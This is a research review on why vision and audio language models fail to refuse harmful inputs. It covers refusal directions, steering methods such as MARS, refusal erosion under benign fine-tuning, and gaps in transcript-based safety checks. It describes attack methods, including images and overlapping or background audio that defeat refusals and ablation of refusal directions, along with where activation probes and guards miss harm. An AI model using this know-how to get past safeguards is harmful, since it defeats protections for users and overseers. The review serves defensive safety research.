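In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) collected 20,531 pictures with content such as blood, guns and pornography, and had a model write a caption for each. They asked three vision-language models to describe the harmful content of either the picture or the caption. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a toxic answer for 86.9% of the captions of gun pictures but only 5.7% of the pictures themselves. The language model it was built on avoided one for 86.4% of the captions, so image training hadn't damaged Qwen-VL-Chat's refusals of text.

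Xu and colleagues found the layers where words of apology gained probability faster than any other words. The models' attention to the harmful words in a caption was highest at about the same layers, and hiding those words at these layers weakened refusals more than hiding them at other layers. The activations for a picture and its caption weren't very similar at these layers. The researchers concluded that training had aligned pictures with text well enough for the models to describe pictures, but not well enough for the layers behind refusal to capture what the pictures mean.

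In one test, adding the caption's average activations to the picture's increased refusals, especially when this was done in the previously identified layers. However, this also gives the model information from the caption, including the harmful words, so refusals would probably increase even if poor alignment weren't the original problem.

The second, better test used a new model trained to make each picture's activations more like those of its caption, without any safety training on images. It avoided a toxic answer for 30.8% of gun pictures, compared with 2.0% for LLaVA-1.6, which has the same backbone. That backbone scored 52.5% on the captions, so closer alignment recovered more than half of its text performance. The two models' training data also differed, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

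Some of these pictures showed only alcohol or cigarettes, and it's not obvious that a model should refuse to describe them. The models were also much weaker than current ones, which refuse many harmful pictures. The account is therefore most useful for explaining why early models refused almost none.

### Why safe pictures also point towards refusal

In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) tried to strengthen refusals of images with a direction calculated only from text (100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions). They amplified this direction while models captioned safe and unsafe images. At most layers, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the text direction carried over. But at one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4% of the safe images.

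This happened because safe and unsafe pictures both had large projections onto the refusal direction. D'Incà and colleagues attribute these projections to a component that pictures share regardless of content, and that overlaps with the direction by chance. The direction was calculated from text instructions without pictures, so the calculation could not separate this component from harm.

Their solution, MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering), first measures the shared component. The researchers show the model 128 plain images in random colours and average the activations. They then subtract this average, *μ*ₙ, from the activations *h* of each new input:

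*h*′ = *h* − *μ*ₙ

In the two-number example, suppose the coloured images average (5, 2), a safe photograph gives (4.5, 1.5) and an unsafe one gives (6, 4). Before the subtraction, the photographs project to 3.9 and 6.8, so both look harmful. After it, they project to −0.7 and 2.2, so only the unsafe one still points towards refusal.

MARS then pushes the activations along the refusal direction, but only if the new projection is positive. The length of the push is the distance from *h*′ to the nearer of two averages calculated from text, one for accepted requests and one for refused requests. This limit is meant to keep the activations within the range that the model normally produces. The size of the projection cancels out of the formula, so a picture that barely falls on the refusal side can still get a full push.

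MARS acts at one layer and only while the model produces the first token of its answer. The researchers choose that layer using only text. They look for one where the direction stays similar on a second set of instructions, separates harmful instructions from harmless ones, and leaves the harmless ones well clear of the boundary.

The table gives each result before and after MARS. The videos showed unsafe content alongside harmless-looking text. MMMU-Pro is a difficult test of reasoning about images.

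| Model | Unsafe pictures refused (%) | Safe pictures refused (%) | Unsafe videos refused (%) | MMMU-Pro accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | Not reported | 26.5 → 26.6 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 28.8 → 69.2 | 34.8 → 34.8 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 4.7 → 11.9 | 36.5 → 36.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 | 28.8 → 88.2 | 39.3 → 39.3 |
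| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 26.2 → 78.2 | 35.6 → 24.5 |

The coloured images make a large difference. Without them, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe pictures. With only eight of them, it refused 4.4%.

D'Incà and colleagues say that MARS generally preserves the models' usefulness, and this held for four of the five models. But Qwen3.5 lost 11.1 points on MMMU-Pro, almost a third of its score. The picture test also counts any refusal to caption an unsafe picture as a success, although a content moderator or a blind user may have good reason to want a description.

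The same overlap could cause a safety check that reads activations to raise false alarms on safe pictures if the check treats a large projection as a sign of danger and its developers haven't corrected for the presence of an image.

### Images can make a model stricter or looser

Before MARS, none of the five models refused more than 0.5% of the safe pictures, even though the activations of safe pictures already pointed towards refusal in the models that D'Incà and colleagues examined. A large projection towards refusal is therefore not enough to make a model refuse. The blank-image study by Zhang, Feng and colleagues supports this, because a white rectangle made some models stricter and others looser, whereas any image should make a model stricter if a large projection were enough.

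Those researchers traced the effect inside five models. A language model reads from left to right, so an image placed after a request can't change the activations for the request itself. Refusals still changed, so the image must act later, either at the positions between the request and the answer or during the answer. Blocking later positions from drawing on the image undid at least part of the change in four of the five models.

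An experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B measured the average change that the image made at the last position before the answer. Adding this change to 100 harmless text requests, without any image in the input, raised refusals from 44 to 65. The image itself raised them to 81, so this position accounts for about half of the effect. A random change of the same size lowered refusals to 39, a difference within the margin of error.

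The researchers also calculated a refusal direction for each model. In three of the five models, the blank image moved activations along this direction toward refusal. In Kimi-VL and one version of LLaVA-1.5, refusals of harmless requests rose by 19 and 15 points, but activations barely moved toward refusal along this direction. Images must therefore affect refusal partly through something other than this direction, at least at the position where the researchers measured.

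Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) studied five models at three layers each in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*. They chose requests that the models refused as text and added images designed to defeat refusal. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the refusal rate fell from 100% to 15.9%. Subtracting the average shift that harmless images cause raised the rate to 61.9%, while subtracting a random direction of the same size left it at 15.9%.

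Harmless images and attack images shifted the activations in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 in every model and layer. The shift also overlapped with a refusal direction calculated from text, but their cosine similarity averaged only 0.35. At that value, about an eighth of the shift's squared length lies along the text direction, so most of the shift is in other directions.

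Yin and colleagues found that subtracting the shift raised refusals by an average of 41 points when they identified refusals by stock phrases, but by 8 points when a language model judged the answers. The second gain was smaller because the judge had already classified most of the unmodified answers as refusals. The evidence that the shift affects refusal is fairly good, but the 41-point figure exaggerates how much safety the method restores. The method also needs separate calibration for each model family, because the shifts in LLaVA-1.5 13B and Pixtral were nearly unrelated and neither worked in the other model.

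### Seeing the danger without refusing

Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied requests in which the typed text seems harmless but the picture reveals the danger. In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, they call the loss of safety in these cases cross-modal safety drift. In a pilot test, a model gave safe responses 98.3% of the time when the danger was in the text, but 53.3% of the time when it was in the picture.

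In 37% of 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B, the model seemed to ignore the dangerous part of the input. In the other 63%, it responded to that part without raising any safety concern. One answer correctly identified a firearm in the picture and then gave general advice on swapping its components. The 2024 explanation doesn't fit such a case well, because the picture's meaning had clearly reached the backbone.

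Xiao and colleagues paired the same unsafe picture with two versions of the text, one openly harmful and one innocent-sounding. The activations for the two versions were similar in general meaning but far apart along a refusal axis. Openly harmful words seem to trigger refusal in a way the picture alone doesn't.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the models pay too little attention to harmful parts of images. Harmful words received 16.23% of the attention given to text, while harmful parts of an image received 2.98% of the attention given to the image. This comparison is weak because an image often takes up hundreds or thousands of positions in the input and a question only a few dozen, so any one part of an image will tend to get a smaller share.

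Their intervention is more informative. They took the model's average activations for harmful text that it refused and subtracted the average for risky image requests that it failed to refuse. Adding this difference to the model's activations made it more inclined to refuse the risky image requests. In the layers most closely tied to refusal, the addition also made it more inclined to refuse harmless requests. At layer 16 of Qwen3-VL-8B, just before those layers, it affected the risky requests much more than the harmless ones. The researchers interpret this earlier effect as awareness of risk, separate from the refusal that follows. That's plausible, but the selective effect could also come from other differences between the two sets of requests.

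Xiao and colleagues then refined the direction by training it, without changing the model. On SIUO, a collection where the picture and text each look safe alone, Qwen3-VL-8B's unsafe answers fell from 46.7% to 19.8%. Answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model wasn't just refusing more. The method worked less well on another collection, HoliSafe, for pictures with visible dangers, where the attack success rate fell from 92.5% to 64.5%.

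Unlike MARS, this method learns from risky image requests as well as text. Its results suggest that activations from refused text can help with images, but they can't show that text alone is enough.

### Neurons shared by text, images and sound

In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for individual neurons that matter for safety in every kind of input, rather than a direction, which combines activity across a whole layer. They scored each neuron by how active it was and how strongly it affected the layer's output. In each layer, they kept the top 3% for harmful inputs, then discarded any that were also in the top 3% for ordinary inputs. They repeated this for text, images and audio, and called the neurons that appeared in all three sets modality-universal safety neurons.

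Switching these neurons off raised the average attack success rate from 29.1% to 45.2% against Qwen2.5-Omni and from 27.7% to 46.5% against VITA-1.5. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons raised the rates by only 1.3 and 0.6 points, and neither model's score on a general test fell.

Tripling the neurons' activity had the opposite effect, lowering Qwen2.5-Omni's attack success rate from 51.2% to 12.2% on text with images and from 23.2% to 8.0% on text with audio. The rate also fell from 33.4% to 16.0% on text with video, although Yu and colleagues had used no video to find the neurons. Refusals of harmless requests barely changed, from 41.3% to 42.0%, but those requests were typed, so refusals of harmless pictures and recordings may have risen.

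The neuron selection has a similar weakness to Foo and Lee's templates. The harmful inputs came from one collection and the ordinary ones from several others, so some neurons may respond to the style of a collection. The image and audio inputs also came with text, which could make neurons that respond to text seem to respond to all types of input. The selected neurons clearly matter for safety, since random ones wouldn't have had such large effects, but it is less certain whether they respond to harm itself.

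### Do the accounts agree?

The studies mostly agree that the backbone uses shared mechanisms to refuse different kinds of input. The most convincing evidence comes from methods that work on a new kind of input without examples of it, such as the text direction that works on speech or the neurons that help with video. But the shared mechanisms need not be a single direction. More than half of the attacks still failed after Yu and colleagues switched off the universal neurons, and the blank image could change refusals without moving the activations along the refusal direction.

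In *Where Is Rank-1 DiM Refusal Intervenable in Multimodal LM Derivatives?*, Han, Choi and Takahashi (2026) tried to weaken refusals with similar interventions in the backbone, the encoder, the projector and the parts that merge images with text. Intervening in the backbone raised the attack success rate from 3.4% to 61.6% for harmful text accompanied by pictures in a vision-language model, and from 3% to 84% for spoken requests to Qwen2-Audio. The corresponding interventions at the projector had almost no effect.

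That contrast doesn't rule out safety-related information outside the backbone. In the picture test, the typed text was already harmful, and swapping in a harmless picture made little difference. On VLGuard's unsafe image requests, the backbone intervention raised the attack success rate by 12 points, compared with 2 at the projector and 3.5 at the encoder, but a stronger encoder intervention raised it by almost 20. Han and colleagues also calculated the backbone direction from text and the others from images or sound, so the interventions differed in more than location. They conclude only that this method works best in the backbone.

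The studies agree less on why the shared refusal mechanism fails to activate. Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to poor alignment between images and text, but a blank image can still change refusals even though it has no harmful meaning to align. The shift that any image causes can't fully explain the failure either, because Xiao and colleagues found very different refusal signals for the same image when only the text changed. In some answers, the model identified the dangerous object and gave advice anyway. These are probably separate problems, and a model can have more than one.

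This limits what developers can achieve by strengthening refusal. If a model hasn't detected the weapon in a picture, pushing it towards refusal may also make it refuse harmless pictures. *AOR-Bench* (2026) found a related trade-off in audio models, where steering them away from refusing harmless requests could also make them refuse fewer harmful ones.

Strengthening refusal also requires a backbone that has learned to refuse. D'Incà and colleagues tried MARS on LLaVA-1.5 13B, which refused only 33 of the 100 harmful written instructions. The direction they calculated from those 33 still raised refusals of unsafe pictures by 28.1 points, about as much as in Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 but less than half the gain in the other three newer models. If refusals of text, speech and images all depend on the same backbone, further training that suppresses refusal there could weaken it for all three at once.

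## What does further training do to refusals inherited from text?

Further training can remove a model's refusals even when every training example is harmless. In the worst result for an audio model, the attack success rate on spoken requests rose from 4.6% to 87.1% after training on ordinary factual questions. Other runs on similar data barely changed the rate, and some lowered it.

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a subject, an accent or a task. Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken a text model's refusals. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr fine-tuned Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on harmless recordings. Their main training data was SD-QA, which contains 6,083 factual questions recorded by native speakers with 11 regional English accents. They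 trained only each model's backbone and left its audio encoder unchanged. They then played the models synthetic recordings of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 939 from SafetyBench, and used a classifier to judge the answers.

### Which harmless recordings do the damage?

Roh and colleagues suspected that harmless recordings do more damage when a model represents them much like harmful requests. They turned every recording into a vector, measured how far each harmless one was from its nearest harmful request, and trained on the closest quarter, half or three quarters. They compared transcripts to measure similarity of meaning. For sound, they used a speech model whose vectors mainly reflect voice, intonation and recording conditions. A third measure combined meaning and sound, and a fourth used each model's own encoder.

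The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench after training on a quarter of SD-QA.

| Quarter used for training | Kimi-Audio (%) | Audio Flamingo 3 (%) | Qwen2.5-Omni (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6 | 7.7 | 0.2 |
| Random | 5.4 | 13.9 | 5.2 |
| Closest in meaning | 87.1 | 20.2 | 9.4 |
| Closest in sound | 34.6 | 2.9 | 23.5 |
| Closest on the mixed measure | 33.1 | 21.4 | Same as next row |
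| Closest by the model's own encoder | 58.1 | 14.8 | 30.1 |
| Farthest in meaning | 3.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| Farthest in sound | 2.1 | 6.0 | 10.8 |

Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers to 24 of the 520 requests before further training, and to 453 after training on the quarter of the recordings closest in meaning to harmful requests. Reading the training data would not have revealed this risk. For example, one of the recordings closest to a harmful request on the mixed measure was a question about when the polio vaccine was developed.

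Similarity of meaning did the most damage to Kimi-Audio, while Qwen2.5-Omni was more vulnerable to similarity of sound. Roh and colleagues attribute this to architecture, arguing that Audio Flamingo 3's projector discards much of the acoustic detail, whereas Qwen2.5-Omni passes its encoder's output to the backbone almost unchanged. That may be right, but the training differed too. Kimi-Audio's learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, was ten times Audio Flamingo 3's, and Kimi-Audio went through the data five times instead of three.

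Random selection gave erratic results. Kimi-Audio's rate was 5.4% after training on a random quarter, 2.9% after a random half and 32.7% after a random three quarters. The paper gives a single result for each condition, so some of this variation could be chance. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, repeated each of their fine-tuning runs on text models three times, changing only the random seed. The share of harmful requests that a model complied with differed between repeats by a median of 5 percentage points and a maximum of 26. Given that spread, chance is unlikely to explain Kimi-Audio's 87.1%, but it could explain most of the differences for Audio Flamingo 3.

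A small experiment with background noise also complicates the explanation based on meaning. When Roh and colleagues added noise to the recordings behind the 87.1% result, Kimi-Audio ended up at 1.0% with café noise and 18.5% with traffic noise. The words hadn't changed, so similar meaning can't be enough to cause the damage. The researchers suggest that the café's background voices made the recordings sound less like the harmful requests, which had a single speaker. The 87.1% run may also have been unusually bad.

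The measured effect also depends on the benchmark. On SafetyBench, the same Kimi-Audio model's rate rose much less, from 14.2% to 26.3%. After training on another collection, its rate rose by 38 points on AdvBench but fell by 2 on SafetyBench. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) similarly reports that a Llama text model fine-tuned on maths problems became safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

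Some training data did little harm. After training on recordings with written reasoning steps, Audio Flamingo 3 stayed below 8.3% on AdvBench and Qwen2.5-Omni below 1.2%. Roh and colleagues think reasoning gives a model a chance to correct itself. But both models also stayed close to their original rates after training on multiple-choice questions with single-letter answers, so reasoning may not be the cause.

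### The same data as text

To test whether the sound caused the damage, Roh and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on transcripts of the recordings closest in meaning. They left out Kimi-Audio because its training software requires audio.

Training on the transcripts lowered Audio Flamingo 3's attack success rate from 7.7% to 2.1% but raised Qwen2.5-Omni's from 0.2% to 16.4%. Training on the recordings raised both rates, to 20.2% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 9.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni. A developer who adapts an audio model using only text can therefore weaken its refusals.

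Roh and colleagues again point to the projector. In their account, Audio Flamingo 3's projector keeps speech far from text inside the backbone, so training on speech affects a region that safety training barely covered. In Qwen2.5-Omni, speech and text overlap, so training on either can disturb the same refusals. They didn't test this explanation by changing the projector, and Qwen2.5-Omni's learning rate was five times Audio Flamingo 3's.

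### Does the model still recognise harm?

Roh and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests but stop refusing them. They measured how strongly harmful recordings projected onto the refusal direction. At layer 26 of Audio Flamingo 3, training on the quarter closest in meaning reduced the average projection from about 186 to 34, and harmful answers rose to 20.2%. After training on three quarters, the projection was 8 and harmful answers reached 32.1%. Training on transcripts of the same closest quarter left the projection close to its original value.

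This is good evidence that refusal weakened in Audio Flamingo 3, but it doesn't test whether the model still recognises harmful requests. The unchanged encoder gives the backbone the same information as before, but the backbone has to work out that a request is harmful, and fine-tuning changed it. The models still understood speech, since their accuracy on a spoken reasoning test fell by at most 5.3 points, but a model can understand a request without recognising that it is harmful.

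The measurements for Qwen2.5-Omni are weaker. The original model answered only one AdvBench request harmfully, so the researchers calculated its refusal direction by comparing 519 refusals with that one answer. The model's projection onto that direction fell from about 310 to 37 after training on recordings and to 42 after training on transcripts, even though the transcripts led to more harmful answers.

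Two findings would count against the claim that a model still recognizes harmful requests after fine-tuning. One is that a classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests using the original model's activations fails on the fine-tuned model. The other is that the fine-tuned model, when told to refuse harmful requests, refuses harmless ones just as often.

Cao and colleagues ran the first of these tests on text models. They trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on the activations of eight original models, then applied them unchanged to 138 versions of those models fine-tuned on harmless text. At the last token of the request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

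The change appeared later, at the last position before the answer. There, the probes' separation of harmful and harmless requests fell to a median of 38% of its original value in versions with weakened refusal, compared with 87% in the other versions. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and those that a model then answered had moved furthest. *DataShield* (2026) also found that fine-tuned text models could still distinguish harmful requests but had become more inclined to comply.

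These results contradict another claim by Roh and colleagues, that fine-tuning a text model destroys both recognition and refusal. They also make the account of audio models more plausible, because an audio model's backbone is a text model. But Cao and colleagues tested no audio models, and a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it.

Where the change occurs matters for a check that reads activations. In the versions with weakened refusal, the original probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests when reading just before the answer, but no more than 3% when reading at the end of the request. Even in the original models, though, the probes at the end of the request flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from unfamiliar collections.

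### Two remedies and their costs

As a first remedy, Roh and colleagues trained the models on the recordings farthest from harmful requests. This lowered Audio Flamingo 3's attack success rate below its original level on both benchmarks, whatever share of the data they used. The remedy was less reliable for Kimi-Audio, where training on the half farthest in meaning lowered the AdvBench rate to 0.2% but raised the SafetyBench rate from 14.2% to 23.3%.

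Qwen2.5-Omni became less safe in almost every condition. The two best SafetyBench results reported for it, 6.54% and 1.73%, are probably copying mistakes. They are identical to the AdvBench figures beside them, and no whole number of SafetyBench's 939 requests gives either percentage.

It isn't clear that distance itself protected Audio Flamingo 3. Training on the quarter of the data closest in sound also made it safer, and by more than training on the farthest quarter did. The method discards between a quarter and three quarters of the training data, and the paper doesn't report how well the resulting models performed their tasks.

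The second remedy was a written system prompt telling the fine-tuned model to refuse harmful requests and explain why. The table shows the attack success rate before and after Roh and colleagues added the prompt.

| Fine-tuned model | AdvBench (%) | SafetyBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 65.6 → 0.0 | 17.8 → 0.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 24.4 → 0.0 | 21.4 → 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.1 → 0.6 | 24.9 → 5.9 |

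Adding the prompt takes almost no effort and brings a large improvement. Roh and colleagues describe these as the most vulnerable versions, but each model had another version with a higher AdvBench rate, including the Kimi-Audio version at 87.1%. They also didn't measure over-refusal, so the experiment can't show that the models used the prompt to pick out harmful requests.

Another option is to mix refusals into the training data. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, fine-tuned a small multilingual text model on harmless instructions. A guard model flagged 5.2% of the original model's answers to harmful Korean requests and an average of 17.9% after fine-tuning. Adding five copies of 47 refusals written by the original model lowered the share to 6.2% in two further runs. But the model then refused about 15% of harmless English requests, up from 9.6% for the original model.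 *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) warns that adding safety examples doesn't reliably preserve refusals, and argues that stock refusals are easy to lose because they have little to do with the content of each request.

### Similar losses in image models

Some models lose refusals during the training that adds vision. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, added vision to Llama 2 Chat after filtering unsafe material out of the training data. The attack success rate on text alone rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, and on image tests it was 96.2%. Some of the lost refusals were unnecessary, since the original model had refused 68% of a set of harmless questions that sounded risky.

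Lee and colleagues then mixed image-based safety examples into the same training. The attack success rate fell to 3.1% on images but was still 44.8% on text, so testing only images would have missed the remaining problem. Adding the safety examples in a separate final stage brought both rates down to 0.7%, but the model then refused 73.2% of the harmless questions.

A model that has already had image-based safety training can lose its refusals too. In *Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs*, Wang, Che and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a safety-trained version of LLaVA-1.5 on six harmless image tasks in turn. Its average attack success rate rose from 2.9% to 42.6%, or to about 62% with the tasks in a different order. They reduced the rate to 4.8% by restoring the earlier values of the weights that mattered most for safety. Average task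 performance also improved, because the model forgot less of the earlier tasks, but accuracy on the last task fell from 56.6% to 52.4%.

### Testing again after adaptation

A model that passed text safety tests before fine-tuning needs to be tested again afterwards with every type of input it accepts. The image results of Lee and colleagues show that a test of one input type can miss damage in another. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, found a similar gap after deliberately training Gemma 3 on racist answers about photographs of faces. On a scale of harmful behaviour from 0 to 100, the model's answers to unrelated questions scored 41.2 in text and 70.7 with images. The two tests used different questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The training data was also harmful, unlike in the other studies.

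For the same reason, each language needs its own tests. Nikkumbh and colleagues measured a rise in flagged Korean answers but detected no change in English, and the rise persisted when they removed all Korean from the training data.

They also found that an automatic judge can overestimate the damage. Three Korean speakers from outside the team, who didn't know which model had written each answer, confirmed that harmful answers had increased, but the increase was only about 40% to 75% as large as the guard model's estimate. Roh and colleagues relied on an automatic classifier, so their figures may also overstate the damage.

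A useful retest would give the model the same harmful and harmless requests in each input type, before and after fine-tuning, and have people read a sample of the answers. It would also use more than one benchmark. Each retrained version needs its own test, even if the training data is the same, because another run can produce a noticeably different model.

A cascade can avoid some of this risk. A developer who only wants a voice assistant to understand a regional accent better can retrain the speech recogniser and leave the text model, with its refusals, unchanged.

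## What does a check on the transcript miss?

A check that reads a transcript can miss words that the speech recogniser got wrong, sounds that aren't words, and meaning that depends on who is speaking or who is nearby. In a cascade, the answering model is also missing this information, which protects it from some harmful inputs but stops it from responding sensibly to others. An end-to-end model can act on sounds that the check never receives.

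### What transcripts do well

A transcript lets an operator use guard models built for written language. *AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) trained a small text model to sort transcripts into "safe" and 15 categories of harm. Using Whisper's transcripts, the model correctly classified 93.6% of the recordings in the paper's main speech test as safe or unsafe. Gemini 3, which received the sound itself, scored 93.4%, and GPT-Audio scored 84.6%.

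Kang and colleagues designed both the test and the categories their guard learned, which gave it an advantage over general-purpose models. On Omni-SafetyBench, an outside benchmark, the guard tied with Gemini 3 at 84.9%, behind GPT-Audio at 91.6%. A small text guard can still come close to much larger audio models when the harm is in the words.

Text guards also make mistakes on accurate text, so a transcript check can miss harmful requests even when the transcription is correct. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful written items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. Some of those items probably fell outside the categories the guards' developers had in mind, so the guards may do better on plainly forbidden requests.

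People can also read a transcript. A reviewer can search it, see which words probably led to a block, and compare it with the recording if the user complains. None of this is practical with a list of codebook numbers or internal activations.

In a cascade, the check also reads the same text as the answering model, so if the recogniser loses a harmful word, neither receives it. The two can still interpret the text differently, since a large model may work out a garbled word that a small guard misinterprets.

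### When a second model writes the transcript

In an end-to-end system, the answering model works from the sound while the check works from another model's transcript, so the transcript may not match the answering model's interpretation. In an example OpenAI gives developers, the recogniser wrote "I had otoo accident", but the speech model correctly replied that the caller had been in an auto accident. That transcription error was harmless, but others could change a check's result.

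Suppose someone asks a voice assistant, "What dose of this sleeping pill is lethal?" The question may be a sign of suicide risk, and a good check would flag it so that the system could offer support. But "lethal" sounds much like "legal". If the system transcribes it that way, the question would seem harmless, and a check on the transcript could miss the risk.

| Word spoken | Word in the transcript | Cascade | End-to-end model with a separate transcript |
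|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Lethal | The check flags the question | The check flags the question |
| Lethal | Legal | The check passes the question, and the text model explains prescription rules | The check passes the question, and the model may answer about a lethal dose |
| Legal | Lethal | The check flags a harmless question | The check flags a harmless question that the model may have understood |

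When the recogniser turns "lethal" into "legal", the cascade fails to help someone who may be in danger, but it doesn't tell them the lethal dose. The end-to-end model might tell them, and because the transcript check has missed the request, the only remaining protection is the model's own training to refuse.

Having the speech model also write the transcript would reduce these disagreements. But OpenAI estimates that this costs 3 to 5 times as much as using a separate recogniser if the model transcribes only the user's latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much if it also receives the whole conversation. The extra context can help with unclear words. If the caller had just described feeling hopeless, for example, a model that received the earlier turns would be more likely to write "lethal".

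### Recognition errors

Even a low error rate can weaken a text check. Ivry and Watanabe tested this in *LALM-as-a-Judge* by replacing one turn of a harmless dialogue with an unsafe one, at five levels of severity. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to score the safety of each dialogue from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), then calculated its sensitivity:

sensitivity = min (*s*₀ − *s*ᵢ)

Here *s*₀ is the average score of the original dialogues and *s*ᵢ is the average score at severity level *i*. The formula uses the severity level at which the score fell least, so it measures how well the judge detects the cases that are hardest for it.

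The check's sensitivity was 0.457 with the exact text, 0.282 with transcripts from the large version of Whisper, and 0.288 with transcripts from a smaller version. On the unsafe turns, the large version got only 2.0% of the words wrong and the smaller one 5.3%, so cutting the errors by more than half didn't improve sensitivity.

Ivry and Watanabe suggest that a safety judgment often depends on a few words, so an error in one of them can remove the evidence. The large recogniser's error rate was also higher for self-harm (2.8%) than for hate, harassment, sexual content or violence (about 1.5% each). But word errors may not explain the whole drop, because only one word in 50 was wrong. Whisper may also have changed the punctuation or how the text was divided into turns. The hardest cases probably included turns with barely noticeable harm, so the drop would likely be smaller for blunt requests.

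The effect also depends on the judge. With the large recogniser's transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's sensitivity fell from 0.080 to 0.015, while MiniCPM-o 4.5's rose from −0.127 to 0.226. An operator therefore needs to test a guard with the recogniser that will supply its transcripts, because their separate scores do not predict how they will work together.

Guards can learn to tolerate some transcription errors. Kang and colleagues converted their written training examples to speech and back to text, so that the examples contained realistic errors. The guard's average accuracy on two speech tests rose from 91.7% to 94.8%, which means it made over a third fewer wrong judgments.

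Recognition errors don't affect all speakers equally. When Wang and colleagues built *VoxSafeBench*, they discarded any synthetic clip in which Whisper got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 9.2% of the African English clips and 6.8% of the Indian English ones, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% for varieties of Chinese. The speech synthesiser may have caused some of the difference. This kind of filtering also makes a benchmark a poor guide to recognition errors, because it removes the clips that are hardest for a transcript check.

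Guards also tend to be weaker outside English. Kang and colleagues trained a guard only on English. Its F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.862 in English, 0.692 in French and 0.562 in Hindi. They made the French and Hindi versions of the test by machine translation and speech synthesis, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the translation, the recogniser or the guard.

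For noisy speech, *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) puts the typical error rate at 8% to 12%, several times higher than in Ivry and Watanabe's tests. It gives the example of a recogniser transcribing "transfer 1000" as "transfer 100". Neither instruction gives a safety guard grounds to block it. The cascade's answering model isn't protected from this error, because it would follow the transcript and move the wrong amount.

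Overlapping voices can make a check and an end-to-end model respond to different requests. In one *VoxSafeBench* test, a speaker makes a harmless request while another voice makes an unsafe one in the background. Depending on the model, 46.8% to 81.6% of the unsafe answers were to requests that the model had handled safely when they came alone, so the overlap often prevented a refusal.

If a recogniser transcribes only the louder voice, a transcript check will miss an unsafe request spoken in the background. In a cascade, the answering model wouldn't receive that request either, so it couldn't act on it. If the recogniser transcribes both voices, the request reaches the answering model, but it also appears in the text the check examines. Wang and colleagues didn't test a cascade, so it is an open question which case is more common.

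### Sounds that aren't words

Gunfire, screams and sexual sounds may not appear in a transcript. Kang and colleagues note that transcripts provide "little to no signal" for recordings without speech. A cascade's answering model can't act on these sounds, so they can't influence it harmfully. But it also can't respond to a scream, and if a parent asks whether a recording is suitable for a child, the model can base its answer only on the words.

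A model that receives the sound can still misjudge it. Wang and colleagues played audio models ordinary speech over either unsafe or harmless background sounds and asked whether each recording was suitable. The models correctly judged 90.8% of the harmless recordings but only 46.9% of the unsafe ones.

*Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test of mixed recordings. Its benchmark, SACRED-Bench, has one part with overlapping harmful and harmless speech, one with harmful sounds behind harmless speech, and one with conversations about harmful subjects. The accompanying typed questions contain nothing openly harmful.

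Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro reportedly succeeded 66% of the time with Google's safeguards switched on. The rate was 37% for overlapping speech, 89% for background sounds and 64% for conversations. Weighting these rates by the stated sizes of the three parts gives 73%, so the 66% figure is only approximate.

Much of that figure measures failures to detect unsuitable audio rather than harmful help from the model. For the overlapping speech and background sounds, the model only had to say whether a recording was suitable, for example for a five-year-old. The researchers counted each wrong approval as a successful attack. A wrong approval could expose a child to something disturbing, but the model itself provided nothing dangerous.

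The conversations do test whether the model will give harmful help, because the typed question asks it to use what the speakers discussed. Gemini gave harmful answers to 55.1% of these questions and misunderstood another 8.8%. The researchers counted both as successful attacks.

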